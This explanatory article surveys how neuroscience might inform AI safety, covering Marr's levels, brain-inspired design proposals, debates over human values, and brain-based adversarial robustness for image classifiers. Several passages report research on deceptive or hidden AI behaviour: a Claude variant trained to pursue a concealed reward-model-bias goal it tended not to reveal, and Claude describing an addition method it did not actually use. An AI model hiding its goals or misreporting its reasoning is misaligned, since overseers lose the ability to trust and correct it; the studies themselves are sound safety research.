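# Neuroscience as a basis for AI safety: brain science and mind-level concepts in the design and oversight of AI

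## What brain science and mind-level concepts could offer AI safety

AI safety research tries to make artificial intelligence useful to people without letting it harm them. Its technical branch works on the AI systems themselves rather than the laws and institutions around them. Most of these systems are artificial neural networks, which engineers train rather than program line by line. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem in explaining how the joint activity of a brain's many small parts produces behaviour.

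Brain science could help in two ways. Engineers could copy the features of brains that seem to make people and animals dependable, which is the main hope of Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) in their research roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Or researchers could leave the AI as it is and borrow only the methods for studying brains. Some of this work hardly concerns neurons and instead uses mind-level concepts, which describe a system by what it represents, believes, wants or feels rather than by its physical parts.

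### Biological and artificial neurons

A biological neuron is a cell with branches, called dendrites, that collect signals from other neurons. When the combined input is strong enough, the cell sends a brief electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, along a fibre called the axon. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where the pulse usually releases chemicals that excite or inhibit the next neuron. Much of learning consists of changes in synapse strength, for which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule in 1949. According to figures in *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026), a human brain runs about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in parallel, each roughly ten million times slower than a semiconductor gate.

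An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of its likeness to the brain. McCulloch and Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate, and Rosenblatt turned that model into a machine that learns. Hubel and Wiesel's findings on the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight, led, through work by Fukushima and LeCun, to the convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images. In both brains and artificial networks, knowledge is stored largely in the strengths of connections, and a pattern of activity across many units, called a representation, can encode a thing or an idea.

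Artificial neural networks resemble brains only in limited ways. Real neurons mostly communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, and the same cell can fire differently on two identical trials, whereas an artificial unit passes on an ordinary number, which is always the same for the same input unless an engineer adds randomness. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single brain circuit can also carry out different functions depending on which signalling chemicals surround it. Brain circuits are full of loops, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones, and vision scientists believe that these recurrent connections help people recognise objects through noise or behind obstacles. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes each piece of text through its layers in one direction, and a loop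 arises only when the model reads its own output back in.

Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. Engineers usually train a network by backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error in the network's output. They then adjust all the weights slightly to reduce that error. The calculation uses information from the whole network, whereas a synapse seems to have access to little more than the spikes of the cells it joins. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) infers from this that brains must use some other mechanism to determine which connections contributed to an error. He et al. leave the matter open, because theorists have found biologically plausible versions of backpropagation and neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain uses anything like it.

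Evolution has given animals inborn abilities, such as detecting threats. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) likens this to the pre-training of an artificial network. Growth and experience in a body then shape these abilities. A language model, by contrast, typically begins with random weights and gets its abilities from data. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, whereas Zador and colleagues stress that animals keep learning.

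Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage over neuroscientists. If they have the weights, they can read every unit, alter any of them and run the same input again as often as they like. Ethical and technical limits prevent neuroscientists from doing this with a living brain.

### How scientists record a brain

Neuroscientists work with partial views of the brain. Electrodes, which are fine probes inserted into the tissue, detect the spikes of nearby cells to within a millisecond. With a recent type, the Neuropixels probe, researchers can record thousands of neurons at once across several brain areas. Calcium imaging relies on the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. Experimenters give the cells a substance that glows more brightly in the presence of calcium, then film them through a microscope. The film often shows the activity of thousands of cells, but the glow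 fades slowly, so spikes that are close in time blur together. Both methods are invasive, so most such data come from animals.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works on people without surgery. It detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds, and it measures them in small blocks of tissue that typically contain hundreds of thousands of neurons each. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It tracks the timing of brain activity to the millisecond, but it pools signals from very large populations of cells and gives only a rough idea of where they come from. Engineers therefore usually have to get cell-by-cell data from mice or monkeys, and settle for fMRI or EEG when they want data on people listening to stories.

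He and colleagues note that scientists can decode many kinds of information from neurons all over a mouse's brain, including what the mouse sees and how it is behaving. But decoding information from a recording, even a good one, does not show that the brain uses it.

### Robustness, specification and assurance

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind divided technical AI safety into three aims. Mineault and colleagues adopted this division, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also uses it.

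Robustness means that a system keeps working safely, or at least fails gracefully, when its inputs differ from its training data. Zador and colleagues give the example of a medical image classifier trained on one hospital's scans. Its performance drops at another hospital with different scanners, patients and imaging procedures, and it cannot correct itself. An attacker can cause the same kind of failure deliberately with an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that people often cannot see the change but the classifier gets it wrong.

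Specification is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its designers intended rather than a substitute that scores well in training. He and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with mismatched shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks trained to name objects in photographs relied more on texture than on shape. Their designers had not intended this, but texture was often enough to identify the objects in the training photographs.

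Assurance means that people can check whether a system works as intended. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a variant of the language model Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to satisfy the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The variant tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features inside its network, meaning patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts, that corresponded to satisfying those biases. Anthropic presents the result as a sign of what such methods might do after further refinement.

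### Marr's three levels

Anyone trying to understand a brain or a network has to decide what kind of explanation to look for. The best-known answer comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his book on vision (1982) that an information-processing device needs explaining at three levels. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, one explains what a device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because people expect a shop's bills to meet conditions that together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or if they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately.

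The algorithmic level covers the representation the device uses for numbers and the procedure it applies to them. With ordinary Arabic numerals, a register can add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. Other representations need other procedures, and some, such as Roman numerals, make multiplication much harder. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child who adds column by column may follow the same algorithm as the shop's machine, with nerve cells in place of wires and transistors. Marr considered the levels only loosely coupled, so a reader could have a complete description of the transistors and still not know why the machine adds.

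Researchers have since studied the same task in language models, which learn from text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models, small by current standards, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. Each model represents a number *a* as a kind of helix, in which one component grows linearly with *a* while others move around circles with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100, at the position given by cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). Each circle works like a dial with *T* marks, and the model adds by turning the dials, a method that bears little resemblance to column addition. For 36 + 59, the dial with ten marks starts at 6 and turns 59 marks to reach 5, the last digit of the answer. The dial with a hundred marks starts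 at 36 and stops at 95.

To test whether the models use the helix to add, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave one of them, GPT-J, a sum with the first number changed, then overwrote its internal state at that number with the helix for the original one. This pushed GPT-J back towards the original answer almost as strongly as restoring the entire original state did (a rise of 7.21 in the model's score for that answer, against 8.34). They also found that attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another, carry the two helices to the end of the sum, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Blocks of artificial neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and later blocks convert it into output.

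Anthropic's researchers described a different procedure for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit exactly, and the model combines the two. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers to get 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation plausible, but they could not learn the model's actual algorithm from either, which is a problem for anyone hoping to check a model by questioning it.

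The computational level is also less obvious than it looks. Engineers know a language model's training objective exactly, unlike a brain's, but that objective is predicting text, not doing arithmetic. *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

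To analyze deception, a concern for safety researchers, He and colleagues use the same scheme. At the computational level, they ask what would count as lying for a language model, and which inputs and internal states cause it. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to mislead, and how it combines the two to produce an answer. At the implementation level, they look for the layers and attention heads responsible. In 2024, they judged that research on the internals of AI models had concentrated on implementation and left the computational level, perhaps the primary one, relatively unexplored.

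Marr's levels do not always separate cleanly. One can describe the classifier that relies on texture as having the task of recognising objects and an algorithm that uses texture, or as having the task of recognising objects by texture. Either description may be justified, according to He et al., who add that the distinction between algorithm and implementation may be less clear in artificial networks than in brains because artificial units are so simple.

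### Design or oversight, neurons or minds

One question about neuroscience and AI safety is whether engineers should build AI like a brain (design) or scientists should only study AI the way they study brains (oversight).

A design proposal assumes that some feature of brains produces safe behaviour and would still do so in a machine. The feature might be the layout of the brain's circuits, or it might be the way the brain learns, which can be copied without changing the artificial network's layout. *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) draws this distinction. Oversight does not depend on brains having such a feature, and the following experiment on Claude would be just as informative if human brains were very bad models of safety. Anthropic did not set out to make Claude resemble a brain, but its researchers modelled the experiment on those in which neuroscientists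 use electrical or magnetic currents to alter activity at a chosen spot in the brain. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its internal activity already contained the planned rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers subtracted that concept, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

The other question is whether to work with neurons or with concepts of the mind. *AI Psychology*, by keltan and Habryka, compares this to the choice between neuroscience, which works from the bottom up, and psychology, which works from the top down. A psychological method may not need access to the network's internals. Ku and colleagues adapted a test of unconscious associations for language models. They gave GPT-4 words such as "home", "salary" and "wedding" and had it choose the name Julia or Ben for each. It often linked Julia with home and Ben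 with salary, but answered cautiously when asked directly whether women are poor at management.

People who favour starting from the mind argue that parts are hard to understand without knowing what they are for. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow remarked in 1961 that a wing would be a great mystery to anyone who did not know that birds fly. György Buzsáki, also a neuroscientist, prefers to start from the brain, because words like "memory" come from everyday psychology and may not fit what neurons do. His worry applies even more to language models, which learn from human writing and so sound like people regardless of what happens inside them.

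The table places eight lines of research on both axes and gives the safety aim that each mainly serves.

| Line of research | Design or oversight | Neurons or mind | Main safety aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image classifiers with recordings from visual cortex | Design | Neurons | Robustness |
| Training language models on brain recordings | Design | Neurons | Specification, robustness |
| Copying the brain's reward system | Design | Both | Specification |
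| Simulating brains | Design | Neurons | All three |
| Building AI from theories of how people think | Design | Mind | Assurance |
| Testing the methods of neuroscience on systems already understood | Oversight | Neurons | Assurance |
| Finding neurons, circuits and concept directions in language models | Oversight | Both | Assurance |
| Describing a model by its beliefs, emotions and character | Oversight | Mind | Assurance |

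Two of the entries belong on both sides of the second axis. Work on the reward system concerns drives, such as hunger or the wish for company, but ties them to particular brain structures. A concept direction is a pattern of activity across many artificial neurons that corresponds to an idea such as honesty, so researchers need both the numbers inside the network and a term from psychology to find one.

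## The argument that the human brain is a working example of a safe mind

Proposals to design AI after the brain share a general argument, which Mineault and colleagues set out in their roadmap. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are generally intelligent, and they usually act safely. They cope with situations unlike any they have met, explore without coming to much harm, grasp what others mean and cooperate.
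2. They owe this partly to how their brains are built and how their brains learn.
3. Scientists can find out which features of the brain are responsible.
4. Engineers can build those features into an AI, where they will have a similar effect.

If all this is true, brain research is a promising route to safer AI, which is all that Mineault and colleagues claim. They think evolution shaped the brain to constrain people's behaviour, so that people could learn from a society and take part in it. An AI with similar constraints would also have a kind of intelligence that people already have experience of dealing with.

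Many of the specific proposals had appeared only in white papers, blog posts and short talks before the roadmap collected eight of them. The table lists the safety aims each proposal would serve and which of Marr's levels it belongs to, where the roadmap assigns one.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Marr's level | Safety aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Train networks to predict the responses of sensory neurons, find out what makes the brain's senses robust and build it into AI | Algorithmic | Robustness |
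| Embodied digital twins | Train models on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, then give them simulated bodies | Algorithmic and implementation | All three |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and its recorded activity | Implementation | All three |
| Better cognitive architectures | Scale up models that treat thinking as reasoning about probabilities | Computational | All three |
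| Fine-tuning on brain data | Train existing AI systems further on brain recordings | Algorithmic | Specification, robustness |
| An evolutionary curriculum | Take AI through stages like those in which animals evolved | Computational | Specification |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer what the brain's learning tries to maximise or minimise | Computational | Specification |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Examine AI systems with tools made for studying brains | None given | Assurance |

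The evolutionary curriculum starts from the fact that animals do not have time to learn everything from scratch. A foal, for example, can walk within minutes of birth. A genome is too small to list every connection in a brain, so it must hold a compact recipe for the wiring. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who co-wrote the roadmap, described a test of this idea to Paul Middlebrooks in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (2024). Zador's group took networks that recognise images and replaced their weights with those predicted by a much smaller network, which estimated the strength of each connection from the positions of the two neurons it joined. This compressed the weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The rebuilt networks performed almost as well as the originals without further training, and they adapted better to new tasks. This is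 some evidence that a small recipe can pass on a skill, but it does not show that one could pass on an instinct for cooperation.

### Baker's stronger version

Garrett Baker goes further in *Neuroscience and Alignment* (2024). He sees three main strategies for making advanced AI safe if the problem turns out to be hard. Developers could give the AI human values (value alignment), make it accept correction from people (corrigibility), or keep it under control and use weaker, trusted systems to help align stronger ones (control). He argues that corrigibility takes difficult philosophical work and that the solutions may not fit today's neural networks, while control requires understanding systems that are unpredictable by nature. He thinks researchers can study value alignment as ordinary science, with very little philosophy, because the human brain is a working example. They would look in the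 brain for human values or, more likely, the mechanisms that generate them. He expects the results to carry over to AI because brains probably exploit the same principles that make artificial neural networks work.

Baker supports this by arguing that researchers would need neuroscience whether or not a limited set of mechanisms produces human values. If one does, neuroscientists could study those mechanisms and leave the rest of the brain alone. If human morality instead takes the whole brain, the usual method of training a model on people's preferences would fail too, because the model would lack some of the necessary computation. Only a digital emulation of a human brain would then be aligned.

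The dilemma is incomplete, because an AI might behave acceptably without having human morality. One commenter suggested that something between written law and a full human mind could be enough, and Baker partly agreed, saying this could hold if values take up only part of the brain. He also granted that an AI whose values correspond to nothing in people might still be corrigible. If alignment did require a complete understanding of the brain, that would show how much work was needed without showing that anyone could do it.

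### Whether humans are safe

People deceive one another and favour their own group. The computer scientist Baldi and the AI safety researcher Segerie conclude that natural intelligence is not safe, citing a history of wars, genocides, extinctions of other species and ever more destructive weapons. They credit humanity's survival to several layers of protection. Each layer has a counterpart in AI, though some of these counterparts barely exist yet.

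| Layer | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Inborn empathy and reluctance to harm others | Designs with a built-in tendency towards empathy, still an open problem |
| Parental | Example, reward and punishment in childhood | Training on human examples and ratings |
| Constitutional | A few explicit principles, such as the Ten Commandments | A short written list of principles |
| Legal | Detailed laws for every area of life | Detailed rules that a system looks up when they apply |
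| Social | Mutual monitoring, and an expectation of honesty | Monitoring by people and other AI systems, and methods for reading a model's reasoning |
| Enforcement | Police, prisons and armies | Confinement and off switches |

Parents, teachers, neighbours, courts and police supply most of these layers, so an engineer who copied only the brain's inborn design would leave out much of what keeps people in check. Baldi and Segerie take some hope from the genetic layer, since evolution produced a degree of empathy and engineers ought to be able to do at least as well. But they add that neither nature nor upbringing has completely solved the problem.

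Mineault and colleagues accept that a faithful copy of a human brain would reproduce its faults. They would not copy even an admirable person such as Gandhi, partly because small errors in the copy or different experiences afterwards could change how it behaved, just as identical twins can lead very different lives. Instead, they propose copying selected properties, chiefly robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want).

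Selective copying is a good answer for perception, because an AI's ability to recognise objects in fog gives little reason to fear that it will become treacherous. It is a weaker answer for theory of mind, since knowing what someone believes is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them. It also changes the original argument, because if researchers have to judge for themselves which human traits are safe, they are using the brain as a source of traits to copy and no longer as a model of safety.

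Zador would copy how animals balance their goals, not the goals themselves. Engineers who want an AI to pursue two objectives usually add them together with fixed weights, a method he called brittle in the interview with Middlebrooks. Animals handle competing goals better. Hunger may come first for a while, but an animal about to be eaten should flee, however hungry it is. Zador wants a robot that washes his dishes, avoids stepping on him and does something sensible if the house catches fire. It need not value its own survival as much as most people value theirs, and he points out that an ant will readily die for its colony. But he does not think anyone yet knows how animals coordinate so many goals, so for now this is a research question rather than a design.

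He suggested another model, the domestication of social animals, in a 2026 personal statement, one of several by individual researchers that accompany *NeuroAI and Beyond*. Social animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and the way people have harnessed those instincts could inspire work on alignment. The comparison is limited because breeders could choose the tamest animals over many generations and never had to manage one that was cleverer than they were.

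### Human values outside human circumstances

Even a person with excellent values might not keep them in a very different situation. One of Baker's critics compared the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle, which always fits its hole because the hole gives it its shape. Social surroundings and biological limits, such as being unable to double the size of one's brain, shape a person's moral reasoning throughout life. If the same decision-making algorithms ran in a brain 357 times larger, that reasoning might no longer fit its circumstances.

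Baker replied that even then, most people would probably keep the drive not to kill their friends and family for something meaningless. In his view, researchers would need to learn what does and does not determine a person's values, but would not need to define justice. Learning this might be hard, but it would still be a technical problem.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of the original claim. The brain is a working example under the conditions in which people live, and an AI would operate under different ones. Baldi and Segerie point out that developers can duplicate an AI quickly and exactly, and that the copies can share information and collaborate or compete. Nobody has seen how a person with many exact copies would behave. Another difference is that a child learns about the world and about right and wrong together, over roughly two decades, whereas developers first train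 a base model and then align it, all in about a year. So engineers who found the source of human values would also have to find out which of these conditions the values depend on.

### What counts as a value in a brain

Another commenter doubted that neuroscience lets anyone avoid philosophy, and wrote that Baker's argument conflates two hypotheses. The first is that the brain represents values so cleanly that scientists could identify them just by examining its activity. The second is that scientists could separate values from everything else in the brain, but only after deciding what should count as a value. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish he did not. A perfect recording of his brain might show both the craving and the wish, but someone would still have to decide which of them an AI should respect.

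Baker answered that neuroscientists can also work from the top down, starting with a concept and looking for its counterpart in the brain. The critic replied that this looks much like solving the conceptual problem directly, which may be easier in AI systems because researchers can manipulate them more freely. Baker agreed that AI systems are more convenient to study and said this was why he worked on machine learning, but he still wanted the results to extend to brains.

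By then they disagreed mainly about whether an account of values has to cover people. The critic would find structures inside an AI that behave like values and steer them according to people's preferences, without any theory of the human brain. Baker compared this to adjusting a set of knobs, which works if some setting gives human values. If alignment is hard, there may be no such setting, and developers may have to change how they train the AI instead. Who is right depends on how close the values of trained AI systems come to human ones, and recording more neurons would not settle that.

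Complete data would not settle the conceptual question either. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that ChatGPT's developers know every connection and weight in the network, but this has not given them any immediate or deep understanding of how it works. Neuroscientists have far less information about any human brain.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience

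The argument also depends on whether findings about brains are useful to engineers, which can be checked against the history of AI. In his 2026 statement, Zador describes that history as one of borrowing ideas from neuroscience, "squinting, and translating them into algorithms." Besides convolutional networks, he cites reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The essay in The Transmitter adds several smaller examples. One is that engineers often switch off random units while training a network, much as real synapses sometimes fail to transmit a signal.

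The same essay argues that the borrowing has largely stopped. About ten years ago, networks with brain-like loops seemed the natural choice for speech and language, but the transformer displaced them after 2017. A transformer has no internal representation of time, so it labels each word with its position in the text. Its central operation, attention, has little to do with what most neuroscientists mean by the word. It multiplies two patterns of activity together, which would be awkward to do with neurons, rather than multiplying activity by weights.

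Zador concedes much of this. He told Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI, the field that joins neuroscience with AI, and that they succeeded because they suit current computer chips so well. Until ChatGPT changed his mind, he also believed that a language model could never be any good without grounding, meaning some connection between its words and the physical world. That prediction drew on how animals learn, and its failure is a reason for caution about similar predictions concerning safety.

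Critics often compare the brain's role in AI to that of birds in aviation. Birds inspired the first aircraft, but engineers do not design airliners by studying birds. Zador answers that an airliner does not have to do what a bird does. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly quietly through a forest and snatch a fish from the water would do well to study birds, and he argues that AI researchers should likewise study the brain because they want machines that can do anything a person can. This is a fair reply about abilities but a less persuasive one about safety, because a safe AI need not be like a person and in some respects should not be.

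Zador also co-wrote a 2023 paper with 26 others that called for more investment in the field. It opens by claiming that neuroscience has "long been an essential driver of progress" in AI, a line quoted in a critical essay, *The promise of NeuroAI*. The paper proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which artificial animals would have to handle the physical world as skilfully as real ones. On AI safety forums, a sceptic replied that scaling up simple systems had worked better than almost all doubters expected, while insights from neuroscience had mattered less and less. Others answered that the authors included senior scientists at leading AI companies, and that much better brain measurements might suddenly make neuroscience useful again. The trend the sceptic described has since continued. Even *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), which argues that brain-like memory and action would make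 AI safer, grants that fewer ideas now come from neuroscience while developers compete to build larger systems on more data.

Experimental evidence on embodiment is mixed. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, describes a study by Felix Hill and colleagues. They trained artificial agents on language and tested them on new combinations of familiar words. Agents that learned in an interactive three-dimensional world got every combination right, while agents that learned from still images did much worse. But Lampinen has seen little evidence from controlled experiments that a body or a physical setting improves language models on language-only tasks.

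Lampinen thinks attempts to build findings about the brain directly into AI have generally not been the most effective use of the science. One reason he gives is that laboratory tasks are too narrow. An adaptive system given a simple test may just reflect the structure of the test. A system that has to solve many problems may also solve each of them differently from one built for that problem alone. A reader objected that people come to the laboratory with a lifetime of varied experience, so a narrow test can still reveal how their brains solve real problems. That is a good defence of the experiments as a way to learn about people, but it does not show that the results will help an engineer.

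In Lampinen's experience, the scientists' training does help. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* he lists the skills of designing good experiments, looking for alternative explanations and analysing complicated behaviour. His colleague Stephanie Chan used these skills to study why language models can learn a new category from a few examples in a prompt without being specifically trained to do so. Chan suspected that the ability came from two features of ordinary language. A few words are very common while many are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. She trained models from scratch on artificial data in which she could vary both features, and found that the two together were enough to produce the ability.

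If Lampinen is right, neuroscience and psychology are more useful for overseeing AI than for designing it, and the objections about war, puddles and the meaning of "value" do not count against using them for oversight.

### Safety, capabilities and funding

If findings about the brain do prove useful to AI, despite the sceptics' doubts, they might make AI more capable sooner than they make it safer. The two worries cannot both apply to the same research, since research that contributes nothing to AI cannot speed it up. But they can apply to different parts of neuroscience.

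Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, considers some brain research harmful because it could help anyone build a more powerful AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience during an animal's life, and a steering subsystem, which supplies innate drives. A full account of how the cortex learns could carry that risk, while an account of the innate drives has more to do with what such an AI would want.

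The roadmap also raises this concern, and it favors proposals that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. This preference is hard to apply because the same change can improve both. A robot that copes better with unfamiliar places, for example, is safer in them and is also a better product. Some people reply that if powerful AI is going to resemble the brain anyway, safety researchers should understand brain-like systems before everyone else does. This helps only if they can learn enough to make such systems safe without showing others how to build them.

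Funders differ in what they want from the field. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that supports neuroscience and longevity research, released the roadmap mainly to advance AI safety. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that also backs such work, held a workshop in 2024 on neurotechnology and brain emulation for safe AI. The US National Science Foundation, which has broader interests, convened the August 2025 workshop behind *NeuroAI and Beyond*. Researchers there identified three gaps for neuroscience to fill: AI's limited ability to deal with the physical world, its brittle learning, and its heavy use of energy and data. Less brittle learning would make AI more robust, but progress on any of the three would also make it more capable or cheaper to run.

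## Making image classifiers robust with recordings from visual cortex

Since 2019, several groups have used findings and recordings from the visual cortex of mice and monkeys to make image classifiers harder to fool with adversarial examples. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a chihuahua photograph that a standard classifier confidently labels a microwave after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models and in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person, but the early work was on images.

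Brains seemed to have solved this problem, since people still recognise the altered images. One explanation divides the patterns in a photograph into robust and non-robust features. Both kinds help to predict the right label for the training photographs, but a small change to the image can make a non-robust feature point to the wrong label. A robust feature, such as the outline of a dog's head, still points to the right one. Training a network only for accuracy on its training photographs does not favour robust features, and there are many more non-robust ones. Evolution, by contrast, favoured visual systems that worked in real environments. Researchers therefore hoped that brain recordings would steer an artificial network towards robust features.

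### Attacks and adversarial training

The most demanding test of a classifier is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows every weight in the network. A common method, projected gradient descent, calculates how to change each pixel to increase the network's error, takes a small step in that direction and repeats this many times. It keeps the size of the total change, δ, within a limit ε. Researchers measure this size in several ways, including the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in increments of 1/255, so an L∞ limit of 4/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to four increments.

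The standard defence, adversarial training, runs such attacks during training. Engineers look for the weights θ that solve

min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label and *L* is the network's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the altered images.

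Adversarial training works better than any other known type of defence, but it slows training, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. According to Mineault et al., by 2024 the most robust networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, had taken about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, and they still did worse than people. Human-level robustness on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, would take several orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4. If brain recordings could make networks equally robust, they might do so with less computation.

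### A fixed model of primary visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks that resemble the brain are harder to fool. The researchers measured how well each of 30 trained networks explained the responses of 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. The networks that explained V1 better also stayed more accurate under weak adversarial attacks (a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

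A correlation could not show that resembling V1 made the networks robust, so they built a model of V1 into the network itself. Their design, VOneNet, replaces the first block of a convolutional network with a front end that training never changes. It processes an image in three steps:

1. It applies a bank of Gabor filters. Each filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges, and it responds strongly where the image contains stripes or an edge of the same width and orientation. The researchers drew the filters' properties from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys.
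2. It passes the results through two kinds of unit, modelled on two kinds of V1 cell. Simple cells keep positive responses and turn negative ones into zero. Complex cells combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so they respond to a stripe wherever exactly it falls.
3. It adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, because a real neuron's spike count varies in roughly this way from one trial to the next.

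An ordinary network then learns to classify images from the output. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that four versions of the network ResNet-50 classified correctly. The corrupted images had common damage, such as blur, snow or heavy compression.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | White-box attacks | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
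| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Training with adversarial noise and altered textures | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

VOneNet's accuracy under attack was within about a point of the adversarially trained network's, and it lost much less accuracy on clean images. But the attacks were very small. Their L∞ limits were 1/1020 (a quarter of one brightness step) and 1/255, while the adversarially trained network had learned to withstand changes of 4/255. At 4/255, VOneNet's accuracy fell nearly to chance.

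Most of the protection also depended on the noise. When Dapello and colleagues removed it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points, to only about four points above the standard network, while accuracy on clean images rose by 2.6 points. Replacing the measured distributions of filter properties with uniform ones made no clear difference under attack but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated this comparison on a smaller set of photographs and found a relative loss of 8.72% on corrupted images. A realistic mix of filters therefore seems to help with ordinary image corruption, but there is little sign that it helps against attacks.

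Noise can make a network look safer than it is, because it disturbs the attacker's calculations. Dapello and colleagues allowed for this by averaging ten calculations at every step of the attack. When they switched the noise off after training and attacked again, more than half of the gain remained. Training with noise had apparently made the later layers rely on more robust features. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement, so noise alone does not explain the result.

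These experiments weaken the correlation that inspired the design. VOneNet explains V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, but the two versions differ greatly in robustness. A network can therefore match V1 well by the usual measure and still be easy to fool.

### Neural regularisation

Building VOneNet required knowing a good deal about what V1 does, but neural regularisation needs less theory. Engineers train a network on its normal task while also training its internal activity to resemble recorded brain activity.

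Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, did this with mice. The animals looked at greyscale photographs, free to run on a treadmill, while the researchers recorded thousands of V1 neurons by calcium imaging. For each pair of photographs, *i* and *j*, they calculated how similar the two patterns of neural activity were. Their measure, *S<sub>ij</sub>*, is the cosine of the angle between the patterns (after subtracting the average response), so it runs from 1 for patterns that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. They calculated the same quantity for the artificial network and trained it to minimise

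*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + α *L*<sub>similarity</sub>

*L*<sub>similarity</sub> = [arctanh(*S<sub>ij</sub>*<sup>network</sup>) − arctanh(*S<sub>ij</sub>*<sup>brain</sup>)]<sup>2</sup>

*L*<sub>task</sub> is the usual classification error, and α sets how much the brain data count. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so a given difference counts for more there. The network only has to treat two photographs as alike to the extent that the mouse's visual cortex does, so its units don't have to correspond to particular neurons. It can also learn this from one set of images while learning to classify another.

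The mice saw most of the pictures only once, so random variation in the neurons' firing made the recordings noisy. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network to predict the neurons' responses from the image, the mouse's pupil and its running speed, and used the predictions in place of the recordings. They checked the predictions on 100 photographs that the mice saw ten times each. Similarities based on single viewings had a correlation of 0.39 with those based on all ten, while similarities based on the predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Training a classifier on the raw recordings instead improved its robustness much less.

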